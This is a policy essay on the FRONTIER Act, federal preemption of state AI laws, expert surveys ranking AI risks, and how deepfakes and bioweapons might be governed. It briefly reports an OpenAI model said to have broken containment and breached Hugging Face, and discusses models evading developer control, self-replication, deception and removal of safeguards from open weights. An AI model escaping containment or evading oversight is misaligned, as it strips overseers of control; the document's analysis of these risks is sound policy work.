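### The fight over preemption

AI companies complain that every state may write its own rules. According to industry figures in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption,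 and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. A late compromise would have cut it to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's likenesses. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated the compromise, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

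Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president cannot cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts that followed, none of which was a statute. They include a proposed FTC statement that federal rules may override some state AI laws.

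The order also told officials to draft a federal law that would replace state rules, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions limit only what officials may propose to Congress, so the task force can still sue over state laws on any subject. State laws on fake sexual images of children fit the child-safety exemption, but none of the exemptions covers images of adults, who are the victims in most of the cases described so far.

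The White House published its framework for a national AI law on 20 March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* explains that it would stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate, and from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. A state could prosecute a terrorist or a man who posts a fake nude, but could not penalise the developer whose model they used. The framework exempts generally applicable child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated abuse material.

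The exemption for child safety did not protect a Utah bill that also addressed catastrophic risk. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for chatbots that many minors might use, a child-protection plan. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a committee in the state's lower house without dissent, and then died in the senate.

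### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Much of it copied the state laws on frontier models, and it would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the override because they feared that technology companies would use it in court to challenge state laws.

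Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both counted over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A company above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed outside organisation to keep checking its work.

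These organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The figures for a biological attack would be guesses, as with Anderljung and Hazell's formula, so two careful organisations could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary stop a company from developing or releasing a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. This power would depend entirely on what counts as catastrophic, and no current American law gives the government anything like it over a frontier model.

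### Three cases under the definition

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets almost the same threshold as California. A model must be foreseeably likely enough to contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. There are three routes to that harm:

- The model helps someone develop or release a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon", and the help is "not publicly available".
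- "With no meaningful human oversight or intervention", the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft here includes fraud.
- The model evades the control of its developer or its user.

Information does not count if people can find it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". This is a marginal-risk test with a fixed baseline, so a developer could not excuse dangerous information by showing that a rival's chatbot already gives it out. The wording is less clear for other kinds of help. For example, a developer might argue that hands-on troubleshooting is already "publicly available" if a free rival model offers it.

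If criminals used a cloned voice and a fake video call to make a company's finance officer transfer $25 million, the loss would be a fortieth of the $1 billion threshold. Forty-one such frauds would together exceed it, but they would probably count as separate incidents. The fraud also wouldn't meet the definition's requirement about how the harm happens, because the criminals direct the software themselves. A model that ran an enormous fraud with no human oversight could qualify, so the definition excludes deepfakes only as people use them now.

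Next, suppose that a chatbot makes two million sexual images of real women at users' request. Nobody dies, but more than 50 of the women may suffer grave psychological injury. The bill does not define "serious injury", but its rules on lawsuits against the outside organisations use the narrower phrase "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that "serious injury" includes psychological harm. Even then, the images would fit none of the routes, however many victims there were, because they are not a weapon, users asked for them, and making them is not murder, assault, extortion or theft.

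In the last case, a group releases a biological weapon that kills 60 people, after a frontier model helped the group solve a problem it could not have solved from public sources. The death toll is above 50 and the weapon fits the first route, so the case qualifies if the model's help contributed materially to the deaths. It would not qualify if the model had only repeated a textbook. It would also fall outside the Act if the help came from a specialised biology model such as ESM3, whose training took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

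| | Deepfake fraud of $25 million | Two million sexual images | Biological attack with 60 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion lost | No | Arguable, if psychological injury counts | Yes |
| One of the three routes | No, people direct the fraud | No | Yes, if the help was not public |
| Catastrophic under the bill | No | No | Yes, if a frontier model materially contributed |

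The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the threshold as "50+", but an attack that killed exactly 50 people and injured nobody would not meet the bill's own threshold.

### What the states would keep

As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves unclear whether the bill covers California's existing obligations, but Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target.

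Its savings clauses, which list what states may still do, leave most deepfake law in place. States could enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, such as fraud and defamation law. They could regulate the people and businesses that use AI, through criminal, privacy, consumer-protection and civil-rights law, as long as they put no duties on developers over how they build, test or release models. They could protect minors from harmful uses of AI, for example those involving sexually explicit content, and set rules for their own agencies. A crime such as the one in SB 926 would survive, because it applies to the person who makes and shares the image.

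State laws on incident reporting are less safe from being overridden. The bill defines that area to include any "material failure of a safety mitigation" in an AI model, and does not limit this to frontier models or catastrophic harm. Suppose a state required developers to report when their image generators' filters failed to block fake nudes. The clause on minors would save the law for images of children, but a company could argue that the federal act overrides it for images of adults. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since the area's heading is about frontier AI, but a court would have to decide.

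Brad Carson, the president of ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, criticised the drafting on similar grounds, warning that courts might apply the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers. He also pointed out that preemption would begin at once and never expire, while the system of outside checks would take years to build. The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan answers that the July version already leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, and that this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft.

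### The position in early December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, "floor preemption". The federal rules would override only state laws that protect people less, so California could keep any part of SB 53 that is stricter than the federal act. Somebody would have to decide which law is stricter when, for example, a state demands faster incident reports but sets lower fines. Companies would also still face different rules in different states, which is what they wanted preemption to end.

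Trahan has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The July bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so she would have to introduce the new version as a new bill.

On 1 December Fiefia proposed a simpler division at a conference in Washington. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he wants states to keep authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He also attacked a three-year freeze on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The June draft included that freeze, but the bill introduced in July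 has no end date, which is worse from his point of view.

His division fits the savings clauses fairly well, and it gives each level of government the problem it has more experience with. States have long prosecuted fraud and sexual offences, while a pandemic would spread across state lines. But deepfakes can cross state lines too. A victim in Utah may need a platform in California to remove an image posted from Ohio, and the Take It Down Act already gives her a federal right to request that. Fiefia does not keep strictly to the division himself, since he plans to reintroduce his own bill on safety plans and incident reports in Utah's next session. He defends such state action on the ground that Congress has not acted. Neither he nor Butler, who was on the same panel, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

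## 2025 to 2026: how experts, international reports and the press rank the two

Fiefia would leave deepfakes to the states and catastrophic risk to the federal government, but researchers and international bodies have continued to list the two together. Most only sort risks into categories, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also tried to rank them in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts, whose average severity scores for AI weapons and for AI-generated false information were almost identical. Those scores are a poor guide to bioweapons and deepfakes, because the survey's categories and its definition of catastrophe are very broad.

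### "Emerging risks" in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. The first is malicious use. The second is malfunctions, which include unreliable systems as well as loss of control. The third is systemic risks, by which they mean effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. In the 2026 edition they divide malicious use into four kinds:

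- AI-generated content and criminal activity, including scams, blackmail and NCII
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks

Deepfake sexual images and cloned voices come under the heading of crime, while fake videos of candidates come under influence.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright. Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to focus on "emerging risks", which they define as risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio writes in his foreword that careful analysis is especially useful at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and that a narrower report complements other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. He and his colleagues also cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments singled out the frontier as a source of particular safety risks.

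These reasons fit biology better than deepfakes. Worry about biological misuse has grown with each generation of leading models, but a classmate can make a fake nude with a cheap app far less advanced than those models. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by classing some risks as emerging even if they already cause documented harm, and general-purpose models do keep making fakes more convincing. However, the newest models can also be biased or leak private data, so the definition alone does not explain why Bengio and colleagues kept deepfakes but dropped bias and privacy. The division of labour with the UN panel probably explains more. If so, dropping bias and privacy does not show that they consider those harms less serious than deepfakes.

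Sexual deepfakes violate the privacy of the people in them, who are overwhelmingly women, so they could have gone under privacy or discrimination. With both topics left out, they appear only as content that criminals produce.

### Three other lists

The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues AI risks without assessing how much each one matters. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts most of them into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human–computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems. The domains contain 24 narrower categories, three of which fall under malicious actors: disinformation and surveillance, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud and targeted manipulation.

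Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, and they mentioned engineered pandemics and widespread disinformation together as dangers that AI could make worse. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, summarise the abilities that this and similar initiatives would restrict as unauthorised self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Their summary does not include deepfakes, although the EU's ban on nudification systems is in effect a red line for some of them.

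Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led their own report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. It covers only non-military AI and sorts risks by their main impact into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. Deepfake fraud comes under misuse and crime. A fake video that showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's 2025 presidential election comes under information integrity. Biology is harder to place because the report mentions access to dangerous knowledge under misuse but puts the spread of dangerous capabilities under catastrophic risks.

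| | Sexual deepfakes | Political deepfakes | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use (content and crime) | Malicious use (influence) | Malicious use (biological and chemical) |
| MIT repository | Malicious actors (fraud and manipulation) | Malicious actors (disinformation) | Malicious actors (weapons and cyberattacks) |
| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Probably misuse and crime | Information integrity | Misuse and crime, or catastrophic risks |

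Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh consider misuse, information integrity and critical systems the most pressing areas at present. They base this partly on a count of AI incidents and hazards in media reports, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025. Deepfakes will nearly always outnumber pandemics in such a count, since journalists mostly report things that have happened. For catastrophic risks, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh rely mainly on tests of what models can do and on expert opinion.

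Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice on priorities avoids this problem by asking two separate questions. One is how urgent a situation is, given the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. The other is how far the consequences could reach and whether anyone could reverse them. An urgent but local harm, such as a wave of deepfake scams, calls for a rapid response and help for victims. An urgent danger with widespread, irreversible consequences calls for tests before a model's release and a way to shut it down afterwards. A government can follow this advice without deciding which harm is worse. The advice is less useful for setting a budget, because it includes no numerical thresholds and two officials could easily disagree about where a given risk belongs.

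### How the expert survey worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to get numbers from experts, who answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Anonymity keeps prominent experts from dominating, and the exchange of reasons clears up disagreements that come only from a misread definition.

The participants came from 37 countries. They needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions on AI risk. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people, or 79 per cent, completed all of them. Participants rated the severity of the repository's 24 risks, each rating only those they claimed to know about. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 71 in false information.

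For each risk, experts distributed 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, so two experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

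The scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or moderately offensive content |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech, or misinformation that affects thousands |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment or incitement that affects thousands |
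| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Large coordinated attacks, or mass radicalisation |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Breakdown of a society, or of truth and trust worldwide |

According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, an online chart of the results, the experts had to rate an event that caused several types of harm at the highest level that applied. A risk could therefore score 5 without causing any deaths.

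The three cases used earlier to test the FRONTIER Act rank very differently on the experts' scale. A biological attack with 60 deaths and a $25 million deepfake fraud are both level 3. Two million sexual images would reach at least level 3 as targeted harassment of thousands of people, and possibly level 4 under the heading for human rights. Only the attack could be catastrophic under the bill, while none of the three is catastrophic on the experts' scale unless someone argues that the images amount to one of the broader social harms.

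### Similar averages, different tails

Under business as usual, weapons and cyberattacks had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, and false information had 3.44. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 and false information 12.8 per cent. The means are still close because they reflect all five severity levels, so more probability at the middle levels can offset less at level 5.

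The distributions below are invented, but they reproduce the published means and, to the nearest whole number, the published chances of catastrophe.

| Level | Weapons and cyberattacks | False information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 17% | 12% |
| 3 | 29% | 36% |
| 4 | 30% | 36% |
| 5 | 21% | 13% |
| **Mean** | **3.49** | **3.44** |

The mean also doesn't reflect how much worse each level is than the one below. Moving from level 4 to level 5 may mean a million deaths, and moving from level 1 to level 2 a few more injuries, but each adds one point. If we count 10 deaths for level 3, 10,000 for level 4, a million for level 5 and none for the lower levels, the expected number of deaths is about 213,000 for the first distribution and 134,000 for the second. The mean scores differ by less than 2 per cent, but the expected deaths differ by about 60 per cent, and nearly all of that difference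 comes from level 5.

The chance of catastrophe is therefore the better measure for comparing the danger of disaster, though reporting it to a decimal place overstates its precision. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 8.9 to 18.1 per cent for false information. If the two groups of experts are treated as separate, a rough calculation puts the gap between the two averages at 0.5 to 16 percentage points. The order is probably right as a summary of what these experts believed. The intervals measure only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not whether the experts were right.

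### Where deepfakes appear in the survey

The experts' definition of "false information" covers AI systems that "inadvertently" produce or spread incorrect or deceptive information, such as a chatbot that invents a medical fact. Deepfakes don't fit this category because people make them deliberately, as when someone fakes a politician's speech.

Political deepfakes fit better under the category of disinformation, surveillance and influence, and the other main uses of deepfakes fit under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary page for the survey, includes both impersonation and "humiliating or sexual imagery" in its definition of fraud. Saeri and colleagues' main table covers only the five risks with the highest means, which include neither category, but their other results limit what the two categories' means could be.

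The means for disinformation and fraud can't be above 3.44, the lowest in the top five. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks still had at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, but only five had more than a 10 per cent chance, and disinformation and fraud were not among them. The four largest reductions from mitigations were 8 to 10 percentage points. The reductions for disinformation and fraud must have been about 8 points or less, so their chance of catastrophe under business as usual was at most about 18 per cent.

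| | Weapons and cyberattacks | False information | Disinformation | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity, business as usual | 3.49 | 3.44 | At most 3.44 | At most 3.44 |
| Catastrophe, business as usual | 21.0% | 12.8% | 5% to about 18% | 5% to about 18% |
| Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 5% to 10% | 5% to 10% | 5% to 10% |
| Experts who named it a top-three concern | 26.8% | At most 21.6% | 22.1% | At most 21.6% |

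Both categories that contain deepfakes rank below weapons and cyberattacks on every measure. The gap is smallest for disinformation in the last row, where the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. Every expert could choose from the full list, but each rated severity only for subjects they knew.

Even exact figures would not measure deepfakes alone, because both categories include other harms. "Disinformation" includes mass surveillance and automated censorship, which could help a dictatorship stay in power without any fake videos. "Fraud" includes plagiarism and text-only scams. A high fraud score based on losses to banks does not measure the harm of sexual images, and an expert who was thinking of those images might have given fraud a low score.

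The category "weapons and cyberattacks" is also broader than bioweapons. It includes malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and several of the published comments are about the cost of cybercrime. Its 21.0 per cent chance of catastrophe therefore covers more than an AI-assisted pandemic. Another category, "dangerous capabilities", had the highest chance of catastrophe, 21.5 per cent, and its definition includes both weapons development and persuasion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in either category.

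### A million deaths or $100 billion

The definition of catastrophe is a bigger problem, because level 5 covers both more than a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion. Those thresholds are equivalent only if each death counts as a $100,000 loss. American regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, which would put a million deaths at over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

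In a large economy, losses can reach $100 billion without anything most people would call a catastrophe. One participant noted that if a million software engineers who had earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would meet the threshold, even if society as a whole was doing well. Cybercrime losses can also reach that level without a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some risks already did more damage than that every year. The change left the scale with no level for a loss of $50 billion.

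The written comments suggest that the threshold confused some participants. Comments on fraud, cyberattacks and false information all give the catastrophic threshold as $20 billion, a fifth of the real figure. The comments are anonymous, so one person may have written them all. Someone who used the $20 billion figure could reasonably conclude that AI fraud was already catastrophic and assign most of the points to level 5.

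Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies, and a simple calculation supports that reading. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, since one event could count under several headings and the risks are probably correlated. Still, a reader who takes each 10 per cent literally has to believe either that the risks overlap a great deal or that a catastrophe by 2030 is very likely.

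Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers. According to Saeri and colleagues, tournaments with stricter definitions, such as one that required 800 million deaths, gave chances between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. The survey's figure for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 times the highest of these. Much of the difference must come from the definitions, because an event that killed two million people would count in the survey but fall far short of that tournament's threshold.

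Who is surveyed probably matters too. Specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, and cite a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. But agreement within a factor of ten is weak support for a figure of 21 per cent, since it would also allow about 2 per cent.

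A better survey would have separate questions about deaths and money, and would separate biological weapons from malware and sexual images from plagiarism. Saeri and colleagues had reason to use broad categories, because participants already had to rate 24 risks under two scenarios and then judge which industries were vulnerable and who was responsible. A shorter survey on only a few kinds of misuse could include more detail.

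### A hypothetical calculation of expected harm

If such a survey existed and gave a probability for an AI-assisted pandemic, whether the pandemic ranked above sexual deepfakes would depend heavily on that number. All the figures in this example are invented.

If sexual deepfakes harmed a million new people each year, and each victim's suffering were as bad as losing a tenth of a year of healthy life, the total loss would be equivalent to 100,000 years of healthy life every year. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed 10 million people who each lost 30 years, the total would be 300 million years. The pandemic's expected yearly harm would be that total multiplied by its yearly probability.

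| Assumed yearly chance of the pandemic | Expected years lost to the pandemic | Years lost to sexual deepfakes | Larger expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000,000 | 100,000 | Pandemic |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | Pandemic |
| 1 in 3,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Deepfakes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 | 100,000 | Deepfakes |

The ranking of the two risks changes at a probability of one in 3,000. Nobody has good enough evidence to say whether the real probability is above or below that, and the absence of an attack so far is compatible with every row. The threshold also depends on the assumed harm. It would be one in 300 if each deepfake victim lost a full year instead of a tenth of one, and one in 30,000 if the pandemic killed 100 million people.

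Only the harm that AI adds should count, which could shrink either column. Someone who shares Parfit's view of extinction would also count the small chance that a pandemic kills everyone, and the lost value of all future generations. Even if that chance were one in a million, this could outweigh everything else in the table.

The risk with the larger total harm is also not always the best place to spend the next pound. A cheap measure that prevents a tenth of the deepfake harm may do more good than an expensive one that barely affects the chance of a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well particular remedies would work, so their results cannot show where extra money would do the most good.

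### From the survey to the headline

Short accounts of the survey leave out much of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), published in July, opens with the claim that AI has a one-in-five chance of acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm that "could kill millions" within five years. One in five is a fair rounding of the highest results. But the experts' estimates also counted a $100 billion loss or the collapse of democracy worldwide, so they did not give a one-in-five chance of millions of deaths.

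Axios linked the findings to the previous week's news that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. That incident is relevant to cyberattacks and loss of control, but it is not evidence about biological weapons, which the survey groups with cyberattacks.

The introduction to MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, wrongly describes the default bars as the percentage of experts who "chose" catastrophic. Each expert spread points over all five levels, so a bar of 21 per cent shows the average probability that experts gave to the catastrophic level. That average could come from a few experts who were nearly certain of catastrophe or from a whole panel that thought it fairly unlikely.

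The top five risks in the chart depend on whether they are ranked by mean severity or by the chance of catastrophe. False information is fifth by mean severity, but seventh at best by chance of catastrophe under business as usual, behind risks such as misaligned AI and failures of governance. It is also not among the five risks whose chance of catastrophe stays above 10 per cent with pragmatic mitigations, which include environmental harm and unemployment. Deliberate disinformation is in neither the top five by severity nor that group of five, yet it is third among the experts' own concerns. A journalist can therefore accurately put disinformation near the top of a list of AI dangers or leave it off, provided the article explains what the list measures.

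## Late 2026: one framework or several

Ranking the two harms would not settle how to govern them, because the size of a harm does not determine which rules it needs. Governments can also use the same statute, regulator, testing laboratory or just reporting form for both harms, and keep everything else separate.

### What the two harms could share

The first argument for a shared framework is that a single company can control a general-purpose model that helps with both kinds of misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2023 that liability, monitoring and customer checks should cover malicious use in general. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsibility for AI risks, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses than models, but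 even they think the few companies at the top of the supply chain should bear some responsibility for what others do with their products.

Some tools are easier than others to use against both deepfakes and bioweapons. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts whether a customer is trying to make a fake nude or a pathogen. Testers could use the same secure facility and the same legal right of access for both risks, but the tests would have little in common. Testers can send an image generator thousands of requests and count the fakes it produces. A chatbot tested for biological risk produces only text, and finding out whether that text helps anyone may take a laboratory trial lasting months.

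Liability rules are even harder to share between the two risks. Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and Wang and colleagues note that the law seldom holds makers of general-purpose products, such as telephones, liable for crimes people plan with them. A woman in a fake sexual image could at least show a court her injury, the image and perhaps the model that made it, but the damages from a pandemic would far exceed what any AI developer could pay. A liability law covering both risks would therefore be useful mainly against deepfakes.

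Access rules and monitoring also depend on the developer keeping the model's weights (its trained parameters) private. Once the developer publishes them, users can remove the safeguards against both sexual images and dangerous biology. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that this can be cheap, though people have also bypassed the safeguards on closed models. CivAI, an American non-profit that demonstrates how AI can be misused, argued for policies on powerful open-weight models in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2026. CivAI's *Press* page also lists its comments on a company that removes safeguards as a business.

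This is a good reason for caution about both harms, but it does not justify a single rule on release. A ban on publishing the most capable chatbots would not affect the small image generators people already have. Many biology tools are also already public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study of 57 leading ones, in which 61.5 per cent of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They accept that a delay can give defenders time to prepare, but it helps only if someone uses that time.

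A joint law might attract more votes, since people who fear voice cloning and people who fear a pandemic could support the same regulator. Narayanan's view that AI ethics and AI safety campaigners have often benefited from each other's work supports this. Two American cases are less encouraging. The Take It Down Act, which deals only with intimate images, passed the House almost unanimously and hardly needed extra support. Fiefia's Utah bill combined child protection with plans for catastrophic risk, and both parts failed after the White House objected. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that combining the two issues in one bill can hurt the more popular one.

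Supporters of a single framework also worry about gaps. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime for pre-release model reviews, independent audits or incident reporting, and no rules that bind every private DNA supplier. Separate laws make such gaps more likely, because each committee can assume another has dealt with the problem. But the EU's AI Act is a single law, and it needed an amendment to ban nudification apps and probably still misses specialised biology models. Gaps depend mostly on how drafters define the systems a law covers, and one bad definition in a single law can leave out both harms.

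### Why the rules might need to differ

The safeguards against deepfakes are mostly separate from those against biological attacks. App stores can refuse nudification apps, platforms can remove images, and police can arrest the people who post them. A biological attacker has to get past laboratories and DNA suppliers, which have no reason to know about image abuse.

Wang and colleagues use biology to show why regulators should look beyond the AI model. They describe a "risk chain" that runs from a bad intention to an idea, then to biological data, a physical organism and its release. At each stage the attacker needs knowledge, money or physical access. They want regulators to identify these constraints, work out which existing rules depend on them, and check whether AI weakens them. For example, if AI spreads knowledge but attackers still need controlled materials, rules on materials keep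 working, but rules that depend on keeping details out of scientific papers may stop working.

They also warn that one overarching AI policy could push aside the people who know each field best. Specialists in weapons control and specialists in image abuse use different terms and tolerate different amounts of risk. Even on biological risk alone, specialists have some differences to reconcile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable on how the AI and biosecurity communities each define and assess risk. These differences are a strong argument against a single set of rules, but a weaker one against a single agency. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, regulates both vaccines and hearing aids, with different staff and requirements for each.

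Thresholds based on computing power don't suit either harm very well, because they miss small deepfake tools and small biology tools. According to Wang and colleagues, they can also leave out misinformation bots and catch harmless climate models. Developers can change their methods to avoid a technical definition. When the EU regulated crops altered with one genetic technique, seed producers began using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be no safer. These problems are a reason not to base any law on computing power alone, but they don't require separate laws for the two harms. A single document can set different thresholds, as Biden's order did when it set a much lower one for biological models.

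The two harms also call for different legal responses. A woman in a fake sexual image needs it taken down, and she may want compensation or a prosecution. Because the dead can't be compensated, weapons control relies on the precautionary principle, under which governments act before they are certain of a danger.

The contrast between redress and prevention is easy to overdo, however. Wang and colleagues would allow rules on the technology itself if three conditions hold:

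- Rules on how people use it would be impractical.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

They think sexual deepfakes may be a candidate for such rules, because software does the harm immediately, cheaply and on a large scale. They give compulsory filters on image generators as an example. Sexual deepfakes therefore need prevention as well as redress, and a law on biological weapons that offered only redress would be close to useless.

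Free-speech law limits rules on deepfakes, such as California's election laws, much more than it limits duties to test models. But it can also matter for weapons rules that restrict what people may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version covering people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also tried to restrict encryption software, but court rulings and executive action later undid those restrictions. A ban on publishing the code of a biology model could face similar objections.

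A shared regulator would also have to divide its attention. Hendrycks thought a long list of interventions would dilute the message about extinction, while according to the distraction argument, rare dangers crowd out common ones. Both could happen within one agency. Deepfakes will take up nearly all the staff's time if managers count closed cases, but bioweapons will always come first if they rank cases by the worst imaginable outcome. Separate budgets within the agency would help. Splitting it in two would not end the competition, since both halves would still depend on the same treasury.

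### Public and private demonstrations

CivAI demonstrates both harms but makes only its deepfake demonstrations public. *Introducing the Deepfake Sandbox* announces a website, launched in July 2024, where people can make a deepfake of themselves in about five seconds. In May 2025, Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* described a session in Sacramento where the group showed legislative staff how AI can help with fraud and disinformation. In *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*, Gross (2025) reports seeing CivAI's biological demonstration. Lucas Hansen, one of CivAI's founders, said the group does not publish it because it might inspire someone to act. CivAI has given more than 100 briefings, covering deepfakes for civil-society groups and biological risks for government, among other topics.

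Other specialists have kept their biological demonstrations private. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) describes a 2023 briefing next to the West Wing of the White House, where Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought officials a sealed container of test tubes. He said a chatbot had told him how to turn ingredients like these into something that could start a pandemic.

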